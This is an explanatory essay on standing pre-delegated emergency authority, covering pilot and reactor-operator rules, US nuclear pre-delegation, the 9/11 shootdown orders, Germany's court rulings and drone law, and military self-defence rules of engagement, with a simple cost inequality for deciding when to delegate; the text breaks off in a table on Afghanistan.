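# Standing pre-delegated authority: how states let responders act before leaders can convene, and whether it fits AI incidents

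## What is standing pre-delegated authority, and when is it worth having?

Pre-delegated authority is permission, granted before an emergency, for a named official or operator to take a specified action without asking again. It is standing if it stays in force until someone withdraws it or it expires, rather than covering a single operation. States rely on it where harm can spread faster than anyone can reach the officials who would normally decide. Governments have used it for nuclear weapons, hijacked aircraft and cyber operations, and civilian safety regulators grant it too. Grid operators hold it for load shedding, which means cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

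That rule is section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. It makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules in the same part of the code "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot who does so must send a written report to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if the FAA asks for one.

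This regulation has most of the parts of any delegation. The holder is the pilot in command, a single identifiable person on every flight. The trigger, meaning the condition that must hold before anyone may use the power, is an emergency that cannot wait. The permitted action is breaking the flight rules, but not other laws. The pilot has a duty to report. The regulation sets no ceiling, in the strict sense of a limit on effects beyond which the responder must still ask permission. The words "to the extent required" keep the deviation in proportion to the emergency, but the pilot never has to stop and call somebody. The power also has no expiry date, so it lasts as long as the regulation does.

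Pilots must report their use of the emergency power only if asked, but they have a more urgent duty when other aircraft may be affected. Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of its manual for pilots, a pilot who uses the power to depart from an air traffic control clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, so the pilot acts without their approval for only a few minutes.

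### The reactor rule

The equivalent rule for US nuclear power plants is tighter. Under section 50.54(x) of Title 10 in the eCFR, the company that holds a plant's licence may take reasonable action that departs from the licence or its technical specifications (the operating limits and required procedures attached to it). It may do so only when the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and no action within the licence that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. Unlike the pilot rule, which needs no minimum rank, paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone carries it out.

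Before this rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed no departures. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), the record of the meeting at which the commissioners approved the proposed rule, includes their reasons for the change. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks of emergency cooling water under nitrogen pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen that need during licensing, and the technical specifications prohibited the step. The commissioners could also imagine several pieces of equipment failing together and leaving the crew with conflicting emergency procedures, or a routine test falling due during an accident and drawing operators away from it.

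After the accident, a review group had recommended that the most senior NRC staff available should concur in any departure. The Commission declined, reasoning that concurrence would amount to amending the licence by an improper route and that there would be no time for it in the cases that mattered. It also thought concurrence would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator, possibly to NRC staff on site who were not qualified to take it on. The commissioners expected companies to use the power rarely. They promised to review each use carefully and to punish only conduct that was unreasonable in the circumstances, though Chilk recorded that they conceded the draft gave little guidance on which situations would qualify.

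Commissioner Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to decide because, as he understood it, ordinary reactor operators had no training in why the technical specifications mattered. The NRC's later reading of the rule is somewhat at odds with his reasoning, because it follows the chain of command rather than competence. According to the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the senior operator is only the lowest rank that may approve. If somebody higher in the company is available, the decision passes to that person, who needs neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. Plants may choose to require approval from both.

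The minimum rank required for approval can also depend on the technology. A newer rule, in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, repeats the emergency power almost word for word but allows approval by a "generally licensed reactor operator" at some types of plant. A separate version of the power covers national security emergencies, which Congress must establish by law or the president by order, so the operator does not judge alone whether one exists.

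### Asking each time, or leaving it to a machine

The NRC also has a procedure for case-by-case approval at the same plants, so the two are easy to compare. It applies when obeying the licence would force, for example, a needless shutdown, and there is time for a telephone call but not to amend the licence. Under the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), the company explains its case, normally on a recorded line, and a regional administrator decides after headquarters agrees. The manual lists nine roles that the NRC should fill for the review, besides any technical specialists, and estimates 150 hours of paperwork per request. The plant must obey its licence until it gets approval, even if no answer comes in time.

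The delay lets the NRC be precise. The administrator specifies which requirement the plant may breach and for how long, rarely more than five days, and can end the permission early. A standing power must cover emergencies that nobody has yet described, so its terms are bound to be looser.

At the other extreme, no person makes the decision. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down automatically, which engineers call a scram. In an example from the NRC's event-reporting guidelines, a forest fire burned close to the power lines serving a plant at full output, the voltage fluctuated, the reactor scrammed, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. Engineers had exercised all the human judgement earlier, when they chose the signals that would trigger the system. Automatic action works when an instrument reading is enough to justify it, but works badly when somebody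 has to interpret the reading or judge whether the remedy would do more good than harm.

Under pre-delegation, leaders decide in advance what responders may do and under what conditions, and a responder on the spot decides whether those conditions are met.

### Always and never

The NRC's guidelines rest on the premise that automatic safety systems should work when needed and should not face frequent or unnecessary demands. Nuclear strategists call a much harsher form of this problem the always/never dilemma. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told US senators that the country must always be able to present a credible nuclear strike capability, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thought otherwise would have a reason to strike first. Nuclear weapons must also never be used accidentally or without authorisation,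 and measures that help meet one of these requirements can make it harder to meet the other.

A lock that leaves a weapon inert without the right code protects against thieves and rogue officers, but it also stops a loyal commander who has lost contact with whoever holds the code. Pre-delegation exists for that commander, who must therefore hold everything needed to issue a valid order. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a comparison of nuclear and cyber command, Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander will necessarily be able to make an unauthorised use look authorised to everyone further down the chain.

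Scholars disagree about how much weight each side deserves. Arceneaux argues that a state endangers crisis stability if, early in a crisis, it gives lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons. Feaver's point about first strikes supports delegation, at least for a state whose leaders an enemy could kill or cut off. But he argues that no single balance is best, because the right balance changes with geopolitics and technology.

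Senior commanders who refuse to delegate can still lose control. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly they restrict their subordinates, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to set up work-arounds that the seniors may not know about. So the likely alternative to a written delegation is sometimes an unwritten one, with no agreed trigger and nobody to report to.

A pilot or a reactor crew faces the same two kinds of failure, though the stakes are smaller. The old reactor rule failed on the "always" side because it barred a necessary step. The newer rule guards against failure on the "never" side by allowing a crew to depart from the licence only when no adequate action within it is immediately apparent.

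### A rough test

A simple inequality puts the trade-off into figures. It is illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. Delegate if

**q × h × T > e × C**

Here q is the chance that the emergency is real, h is the harm it does per minute, and T is the number of minutes needed to convene the leaders who would otherwise decide. The extra chance that the responder acts wrongly, compared with those leaders, is e, and C is the harm a wrong action does. The left side is therefore the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected additional harm from errors if the responder doesn't wait.

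Suppose q is 0.8, h is $2 million a minute and T is 40 minutes. Waiting then costs 0.8 × 2 × 40, or $64 million. If e is 0.15 and C is $300 million, the added error costs $45 million, so delegation is worth having. If C is $500 million instead, the added error costs $75 million and delegation is not worth having. The two costs are equal when C is about $427 million.

Better communications can make delegation unnecessary by letting leaders convene sooner. With C at $300 million, leaders who could convene in less than about 28 minutes should keep the decision. Feaver recommended this kind of spending to the Senate, on links that would give a president immediate access to advisers. The test assumes that the responder's action stops the harm immediately and completely. If it stopped only half the harm, the left side would fall to $32 million, and delegating would no longer be justified with C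 at $300 million.

Reversible actions are easier to delegate because leaders can keep C small by undoing a mistake, which they can't do if a responder wrongly shoots down an aircraft. Say a responder wrongly disconnects a system, the disconnection costs $1 million a minute, and the leaders restore service as soon as they convene. After 40 minutes C is $40 million, and even a responder with an e of 0.5 adds only $20 million in expected cost. T doesn't affect the comparison here, because a longer wait raises the cost of the mistake and the harm from the emergency in the same proportion, which leaves harm per minute on each side to compare.

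Feaver and Geers reach a similar view without the arithmetic. They find the case for nuclear pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air defence missiles, than for offensive ones. Defensive weapons are useful only for a very short time, and unauthorised use might do less damage because the weapons would explode mainly in US and Canadian airspace, not on enemy territory. The case for delegating can also be weaker where the harm is temporary, as Feaver and Geers say the effects of cyber attacks often are, because h is lower and leaders have more time to deliberate.

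The drafter of a rule won't know these quantities precisely but can still push them in the right direction. Each part of a delegation affects at least one of them.

| Part | What it affects | Pilot rule | Reactor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | e | Pilot in command | Licensed senior operator, or someone more senior |
| Trigger | q, h and T | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Immediate danger to the public, and no adequate step within the licence apparent |
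| Permitted action | C | Breaking general flight rules | Departing from the licence or technical specifications |
| Ceiling | C | None fixed; only as far as the emergency requires | None fixed; the action must be reasonable |
| Duty to report | e, as reviewers learn from past uses | Written report if the FAA asks | Prompt notice and a written report every time |
| Expiry | All of them, since they change over time | None | None |

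The test leaves out legitimacy. Feaver and Geers treat civilian control as a third requirement, alongside "always" and "never". A commander could score better than the president on every number above and still be the wrong person to decide. They do not think pre-delegation necessarily fails this requirement, because elected leaders write the instructions, can make them as narrow as they like, and can take command back once communications return. But officers and civilians may disagree about C. An officer may want to use a weapon before losing it, while a civilian would accept the loss to keep a war from growing.

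Abuse is also missing, because e counts only honest mistakes. Someone who intends to misuse a power can choose when to do it, and may pick a time when nobody can check. Nuclear pre-delegation depends on the integrity of the commanders who hold it, and Feaver and Geers consider that reliance a real risk despite the resources spent on screening and training.

An adversary who knows the trigger may also be able to fake it, and would do so when a mistaken response would do the most harm. The test doesn't account for this because it treats false alarms as bad luck. Publishing the terms of a delegation can help deter an attack, but publishing too much helps the enemy defeat the system. Deception is especially dangerous on computer networks, where attackers hide behind other people's machines and a counterattack could hit a bystander. Feaver and Geers would for now mostly limit cyber pre-delegation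 to defence, because a defender who only blocks malicious code doesn't immediately need to know who sent it.

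## Who may act if the president cannot be reached?

Pilots and reactor crews may act alone because their emergencies leave no time to call for permission. Nuclear war and hijacked airliners add a further problem, because the only person with the right to decide may be dead, in flight or on an unreliable phone line. President Eisenhower dealt with this problem for nuclear weapons in the 1950s, in writing and in secret. Nobody in the United States had clearly done the same for hijacked airliners before 11 September 2001. Germany tried to do so by statute, but its Constitutional Court struck down the central provisions.

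### Eisenhower's instructions

Advance permission to use nuclear weapons was first given for air defence. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament against Soviet bombers, since a large blast would make up for poor aim. The panel wanted defenders to fire as soon as they detected an attack, so it also asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It thought the risk to people below was small because the warheads were low in yield and would explode high up. Eisenhower signed an authorisation in April 1956, according to *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a briefing from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The first of the weapons,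 an air-to-air rocket called the Genie, did not enter service until January 1957.

By then officials were drafting a much wider authority. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, summarises a February 1957 version that let a commander act if unable to get a decision from the president, or if, in the commander's own judgement, there was no time to wait for one. The second condition is far looser, because a commander could meet it even when the president could be reached. The draft ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited any strike to the necessary weapons and military targets, and required an immediate report to the president.

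Eisenhower approved the authorisation in May 1957. It covered attacks on US territory that left no time for consultation, the defence of forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the country if enemy action had prevented a presidential decision. The State Department and the Pentagon spent about two years turning it into instructions for named commanders, which Eisenhower approved in 1959 and kept revising into 1960.

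President Eisenhower gave several military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States if neither the president nor the president's successors could be reached (National Security Archive 2001).

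A commander's authority depended on where the weapons would explode. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, set out the rules in a 1964 memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. Senior commanders could attack military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers, without consulting anyone. If Soviet forces attacked US troops overseas, the commander had to make every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" to reach the president. A commander who failed to get through, or who had to act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat, could strike the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union. The Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory only if Soviet strategic forces had struck the United States and nobody could reach the president.

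The instructions raised the limit on a commander's response in steps, and required commanders to try harder to get permission as the risk of a wider war grew. Their one large gap was that, as Burr points out, they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad. A commander in Europe who had lost contact with Washington and was losing to a conventional tank attack could have used nuclear weapons first without breaking the rules.

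The drafters also had to define what counted as being out of reach. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Atlantic commander to identify every means of communication in advance and to use all of them. The commander could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only if communications proved impossible. That wording treats a loss of contact with Washington as proof of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's insistence that a commander know "in fact" that the attack had happened. However, censors have removed so much of the order that it may have contained other checks. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could speak to the president or a successor.

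Eisenhower worried most about sub-delegation, the passing of delegated power further down the chain of command. In June 1958 he said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. That December he objected to letting the authority pass to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval. He wanted only six or seven people to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to brief the commanders so that they would all understand the terms the same way.

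Feaver and Geers recount that in 1957 General Curtis LeMay of the Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes, he would destroy the planes before they took off. None of the published terms of pre-delegation covers bombers still on Soviet airfields, but LeMay believed that in practice he had the authority to attack them.

### What later presidents kept

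Kennedy left the instructions in place, so they were in force during the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis. Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative", according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

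In October 1962 General John Gerhart, who commanded the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), asked the Joint Chiefs whether the war plan for Cuba, which allowed only conventional explosives around Florida, overrode his standing authority to use nuclear weapons. The chiefs replied that defences there must stay non-nuclear unless a pattern of enemy action elsewhere indicated an attack. Superiors could therefore narrow a standing authority within days, and the missile battalion that Gerhart sent to Florida carried only conventional warheads. But Gerhart had pointed out that most batteries of the same missile had no conventional warheads. An officer in the Joint Chiefs' war room had to ask whether this was true, and learned that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. If the chiefs had extended the restriction to the whole country, they would have left those batteries almost without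 usable weapons.

The crisis may have influenced Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense. In January 1963 he worried aloud that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he concluded that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". But fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions that were basically the same as Eisenhower's.

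Feaver and Geers write that the policy had gone much further by 1968, when a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or he could not be found. In October 1968, Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond to one country without striking the other, and requiring them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons only. The second change would have closed the gap that Eisenhower had left. It is unclear when pre-delegation ended. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the government planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the arrangements, while the National Security Archive cites research by the analyst Bruce Blair indicating that pre-delegation lasted until at least the late 1980s. Both may be right if the revocation was only partial.

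Part of the secret came out early. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, the head of continental air defence, told a magazine that the president had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft, "without reference to anybody". Almost nobody reacted until the *New York Times* repeated the story a year later, and the Pentagon then tightened its ban on public comment. The wider instructions stayed secret for much longer. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent, raised the subject during the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. A historian mentioned the instructions in print in 1983, the first documents were released in 1998, and the 1959 text followed in 2001 with parts still missing.

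The US government kept the instructions secret partly because Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies who learned of them would try to restrict the use of the weapons or even expel US forces. But those allies had an obvious interest in knowing that an American general might start a nuclear war on their territory, and the secrecy denied them any say in it.

### Does the nuclear case carry over to cyber operations?

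Feaver and Geers argue that the pressures behind Eisenhower's decision have returned with cyber conflict. Attacks are fast and often unexpected, and few political leaders understand the technology. They prefer pre-delegation to the alternatives. Presidential succession is slow and could put someone who knows nothing of the plans in charge of a war, while passing command automatically down the military chain could produce several acting presidents as communications fail and recover. They also give reasons against delegation, including that attackers are hard to identify and that cyber attacks do not threaten a country's existence. They prefer defence but would allow a counterstrike that damages an adversary's computers only when nothing else would stop a grievous attack.

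Their argument from speed is weaker than it looks. They say that malicious code often does its damage before a commander can even collect evidence, but that supports automatic defences more than delegation. Elsewhere in the chapter they say that cyber operations usually move at human speed, through many steps at which defenders can catch them, which would give leaders time to decide. Both claims may be true, but of different attacks. If so, delegation helps only when an attack is too fast for leaders to respond but slow enough for a commander to do so.

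The nuclear record also gives little support for limiting delegation to defence. Eisenhower's first authorisation covered only air defence, but within thirteen months he had approved another that included retaliation. Feaver and Geers acknowledge this drift and expect it to be even more likely with cyber weapons, which do less damage. Defensive delegation was not clearly safer, either. In research presented in the National Security Archive's 2010 briefing, the historian Christopher Bright raises the possibility that air defence weapons were among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because the military had deployed them so widely and already had permission to use them.

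Some experimental evidence supports the idea that unreliable communications push governments towards delegation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes a wargame with 580 players in which fear of cyber vulnerabilities encouraged players to delegate or automate nuclear launch authority, though it gave them no immediate reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. This is evidence of what people choose under pressure, but it doesn't establish whether those choices are good.

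### The morning of 11 September

Before September 2001, air defenders understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order them to shoot down an airliner. Planners assumed a hostile airliner would come from abroad, which would leave time to identify it. For a hijacking inside the country, the FAA was to ask the Pentagon for an escort, the Pentagon would seek approval from the secretary's office, and NORAD would then send fighters to follow the aircraft from five miles behind. The procedure did not provide for an interception.

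The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up to investigate the attacks, reconstructed how much warning NORAD's north-eastern sector received.

| Flight | First word to the air defenders | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:37 | 8:46 | Nine minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | 9:34, as missing; 9:36, as an unidentified aircraft near the White House | 9:37 | One or two minutes to react |
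| United 93 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None; the aircraft had already crashed |

Pre-delegated authority could not have saved the first three targets on September 11. It removes the wait for leaders to decide, but most of the delay that morning came earlier, in finding the hijacked aircraft and telling the military about them. The hijackers had switched off or altered the signals that identify an airliner on radar. When two fighters took off from Cape Cod, American 11 had already hit the World Trade Center, and the fighters' controllers had no target to give them.

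Some people acted without waiting for permission. Controllers in Boston bypassed their own chain of command to call the military, and General Larry Arnold, who commanded NORAD's forces in the continental United States, told the sector commander to launch the fighters and "we'll get authorities later". At the FAA's command centre, Ben Sliney ordered every aircraft in the country to land, which nobody had done before, and about 4,500 landed safely. Leaders could easily have reversed all these decisions. But when controllers in Cleveland offered at 9:36 to ask a nearby base for help with United 93, the command centre replied that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later FAA headquarters had still not decided, and it never made the request.

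United 93 crashed at 10:03, after its passengers attacked the hijackers. Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Cheney, in the White House shelter, authorised fighters to engage it. Officials were following a projection of its course and did not know it had crashed. Cheney and President Bush remembered an earlier call in which Bush had agreed to such an order, but the Commission found no documentary evidence of that call. Bush confirmed the order by 10:20. The order reached the north-eastern sector by instant message at 10:31, 28 minutes after the crash.

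The message did not get past the sector to the pilots. The sector's commander told the Commission that he did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers held it back because they were unsure how pilots should carry it out. Their pilots over Washington had instructions only to identify aircraft by type and tail number, and had heard shortly after 10:10 that they had no clearance to shoot. The message was an instruction to shoot down aircraft that did not respond, but it did not define a failure to respond or specify who would judge it. A drafter with more time can settle both questions in advance.

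A second group of fighters had the opposite orders. The Secret Service asked the Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base to protect the capital, relaying what an agent in the White House described as the vice president's instructions. The Guard's commander told pilots who took off at 10:42 or later that they could decide for themselves whether to shoot. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about these aircraft, and there is no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew either. At about 10:30, Cheney had again ordered the military to bring down an approaching aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

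If United 93 had flown on, NORAD would have had between 6 and 16 minutes to find it, intercept it and obtain authority to shoot it down. NORAD officials insisted that they would have succeeded. The 9/11 Commission doubted it, partly because the pilots did not know that airliners were the threat.

Some standing authority may already have existed. In a preliminary paper, *Memorandum for the Record*, 9/11 Commission staff examined NORAD's rules of engagement, which govern when and how forces may use force. Even in peacetime, the rules let NORAD's commander declare a force hostile and order an attack on it, and the definition of a hostile force included civilians and terrorists. The drafters had expected an attack from abroad, but the staff found nothing that excluded one from inside the country. But at 10:16 and 10:26 the continental headquarters told its western sector that peacetime rules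 still applied, and nobody treated those rules as permission to fire. The staff were tentative and parts of the rules are still secret, but if the staff were right, the responders had a power that they did not realise covered their situation.

### Two generals

The government soon made the delegation explicit. *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets* (Schmitt, 2001) reported on 27 September that Bush had authorised two Air Force generals to order, without checking with him first, the destruction of airliners that threatened American cities. The source, General Ralph Eberhart, the head of NORAD, said the generals would use the power only as a last resort. An archived report from the same week (Fox News, 2015) identifies them as Arnold, for the 48 contiguous states, and General Norton Schwartz, for Alaska. Arnold's staff had sent the 10:31 message that went no further than the sector.

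Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that he had written the new rules with General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and that there were "a lot of safeguards in place", according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Generals now able to down airplanes* (2001). Like Eisenhower, Bush gave the power to a few senior officers and kept the details secret, including the exact trigger for using it. But this time the public learned within weeks that the delegation existed and who held it, so Congress and the press could question it while it was in force.

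### Germany's answer

Germany's Aviation Security Act also let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use as a weapon against people. If the cabinet could not decide in time, the defence minister could give the order in agreement with the interior minister. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the power, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2006 (*Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, 2006).

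One reason was human dignity. The Court held that a state that kills innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats the passengers as objects. It rejected the argument that they were going to die anyway, because a life has the same constitutional protection however little of it remains. It also dismissed as fiction the idea that people consent to this risk when they board. Finally, it doubted that anyone deciding in those few minutes would have complete and correct information. The case of the medical helicopter over Washington supports that doubt.

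The previous section's inequality cannot represent this objection because it treats the passengers' deaths as a harm that saving enough lives on the ground could outweigh. The Court held that no number of lives saved could justify this action, so the prohibition was absolute and bound the cabinet as well as any minister. The dignity objection did not extend to unmanned aircraft or to those carrying only the attackers.

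The other grounds concerned who may use soldiers inside Germany, and with what weapons. For an emergency affecting more than one state, the constitution gives the decision to the federal government, meaning the whole cabinet. The judges noted that there would generally be very little time, so individual ministers would regularly decide in the cabinet's place, not just in exceptional cases. They concluded that the constitution's procedure did not suit such operations, whereas Eisenhower treated the same shortage of time as a reason to delegate.

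The Court reviewed the Act again after the states of Bavaria and Hesse challenged it. In 2012 its two chambers, sitting together, relaxed the earlier ruling by accepting that the forces could use military weapons in exceptional disasters, but they did not relax the rule about who decides. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), only the cabinet acting collectively may order a deployment in an emergency that crosses state lines, however urgent the case. The Court therefore voided the defence minister's power to make urgent decisions alone. It upheld the forces' powers to divert aircraft, force them to land and fire warning shots, provided that someone with the authority to order the deployment has done so.

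At the request of air traffic control, the forces may check, divert or warn a suspicious aircraft as simple technical help, without a cabinet decision. Once it becomes clear that somebody means to use the aircraft as a weapon, that basis disappears, and the forces need a formal deployment order to continue. In an emergency across several states, they therefore have less authority when the danger is most certain, until the cabinet decides. Requiring a cabinet decision keeps any one minister from sending soldiers into action at home, but an airliner at full speed may not leave time for one.

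Germany has since faced drone incidents, which largely avoid both objections because drones carry no passengers and many of the incidents take place within one state. Under the old law, the defence and interior ministers had to agree before the armed forces could help a state prevent a regional disaster, according to the government's draft amendment, published by the Bundestag. Soldiers giving this help also could not use weapons or other means to stop a drone, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the interior committee's report.

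Parliament changed this on 26 February 2026. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reported that the governing parties and the far-right AfD voted to let the armed forces intercept or shoot down drones. The upper house approved the law on 6 March. According to *Bundesrat Backs Law Authorizing Bundeswehr to Shoot Down Threat Drones*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, the defence ministry alone now decides whether to deploy them. This fits the draft law's stated aim of faster decisions on regional deployments.

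The amendment has not ended the argument about who should respond. *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) proposes that soldiers deal with reconnaissance drones over military sites and state police with those over civilian ones. In August 2026 the Green parliamentary group (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2026) called for a security policy that treats drones as a threat inside Germany as well as on the battlefield, citing more than 1,000 suspicious flights that federal police registered in 2025. An ordinary law cannot override the 2013 ruling, because the Court based it on the constitution. The defence minister would therefore presumably still have to wait for the cabinet if a swarm of drones threatened several states at once.

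## What may a military unit do in self-defence without asking?

Every US unit commander, from the captain of a warship to the lieutenant who leads a platoon, has authority to fire in self-defence. That is far more people than ever received Eisenhower's nuclear instructions. The terms are in the Standing Rules of Engagement (CJCSI 3121.01B), which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 with the secretary of defense's approval. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy in response to a freedom of information request.

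Unit commanders always have the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units, and other US forces nearby, against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property the government has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that obstructs a US mission. Troops at any level may judge from the facts they have at the time whether an attack is imminent, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

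A unit commander has both the authority and a duty to act in self-defence, so holding fire can break the rules. The pilot and reactor rules permit people to act without requiring it.

Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, but the US instruction defines both terms broadly. Force is necessary whenever there is a hostile act or hostile intent, and for as long as either continues, so necessity adds no further requirement. Many countries' rules are stricter and allow deadly force only when lesser means have failed or would be unreasonable, according to Trumbull's *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*. Under the US rules, a proportionate response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is needed to end the threat decisively. Troops should give a warning if they have time.

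The published text sets no limit on casualties, but it does restrict whom a unit may protect. Only the president or the secretary of defense may extend self-defence to foreign forces or foreign civilians.

Individual soldiers have less freedom than their commanders. A unit commander may limit self-defence by the unit's members, for instance by telling sentries not to shoot without an order. The 2005 edition reworded the definition to make clear that an individual's right to self-defence is not absolute, according to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the US Army's handbook for its lawyers. Any commander who tightens rules that the secretary has approved must notify the secretary as soon as practicable, so the secretary can see if cautious officers are narrowing the delegation.

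Once the government has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or are out of action through wounds or sickness. Few officials can make such a declaration, and censors removed the passage that identifies them.

The instruction stays in force until somebody rescinds it. A new edition was due in 2014 but had not appeared by June 2015, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016). The Army's lawyers still treated the 2005 edition as current in 2020, and that was the edition the Pentagon released in 2023. Most of the instruction is secret, so the government could have replaced it since then without the public knowing.

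### Two ships

The rules began as guidance for the Navy, according to *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016) by Gary Corn, then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. In the 1980s US and Soviet ships shadowed each other closely, and a captain could start a war by overreacting to a probe or lose an aircraft carrier by waiting. In 1986, Corn writes, the secretary of defense gave naval forces standing authority to respond to an imminent attack as well as an actual one.

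Two crews in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes with that authority within two years. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi pilot fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, apparently mistaking it for a merchant ship bound for Iran. The crew did not fire at his jet, and 37 sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's official investigation concluded that the rules had been good enough, since they allowed the ship to warn the aircraft and to defend itself against hostile intent without waiting to be hit.

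Not everyone agreed, and Corn writes that later changes gave ships stronger authority to defend themselves. The attack also helped persuade the United States to start protecting Kuwaiti tankers, which drew its Navy further into the conflict and put captains who knew what had happened to the *Stark* in more dangerous waters.

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, although crew members had told the captain it was descending towards them. Fogarty suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviewed the findings and thought the captain had acted reasonably on the information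 available.

Neither inquiry put the main blame on the wording of the rules. The *Stark*'s crew had permission to act but did not use it, and the same may be true of NORAD's officers in 2001. The *Vincennes*'s captain used his permission, relying on a false report. Looser rules might have encouraged the *Stark*'s crew to shoot, but they would not have corrected the *Vincennes* crew's misreading of its instruments.

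In October 1988 the Joint Chiefs revised the rules, mainly because crews had applied the self-defence provisions inconsistently. The 2005 edition lists points to consider before firing at an aircraft in self-defence, including the difficulty of identifying it, the presence of civilian aircraft, and the chance that the crew is lost, in distress or no longer in control. The list would have reminded the *Vincennes*'s captain to consider airliners, but he would still have had to weigh that possibility against reports that the aircraft was diving.

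### Hostile intent on land

At sea, hostile intent usually means a ship or aircraft preparing to attack. In Iraq and Afghanistan, troops had to recognise it in people in ordinary clothes who might be farmers. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) compares how US, French, German and British forces in Afghanistan handled this problem, using more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers.

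US troops treated hostile intent as part of self-defence, so they could always respond to it. The other three countries limited self-defence to attacks that were under way or about to begin. Their troops needed separate permission to shoot at a less direct threat, because that counted as an offensive act. Commanders could withhold that permission or grant it as a standing authority, as a British commander did in May 2009. The interviewees described clear differences in practice.

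| Situation | US troops | Most European troops |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker fires, then drops the weapon | Could fire back | Hesitated, or could not fire |
| Somebody digs beside a road | Could fire if there was reason to suspect a bomb | Would not fire |
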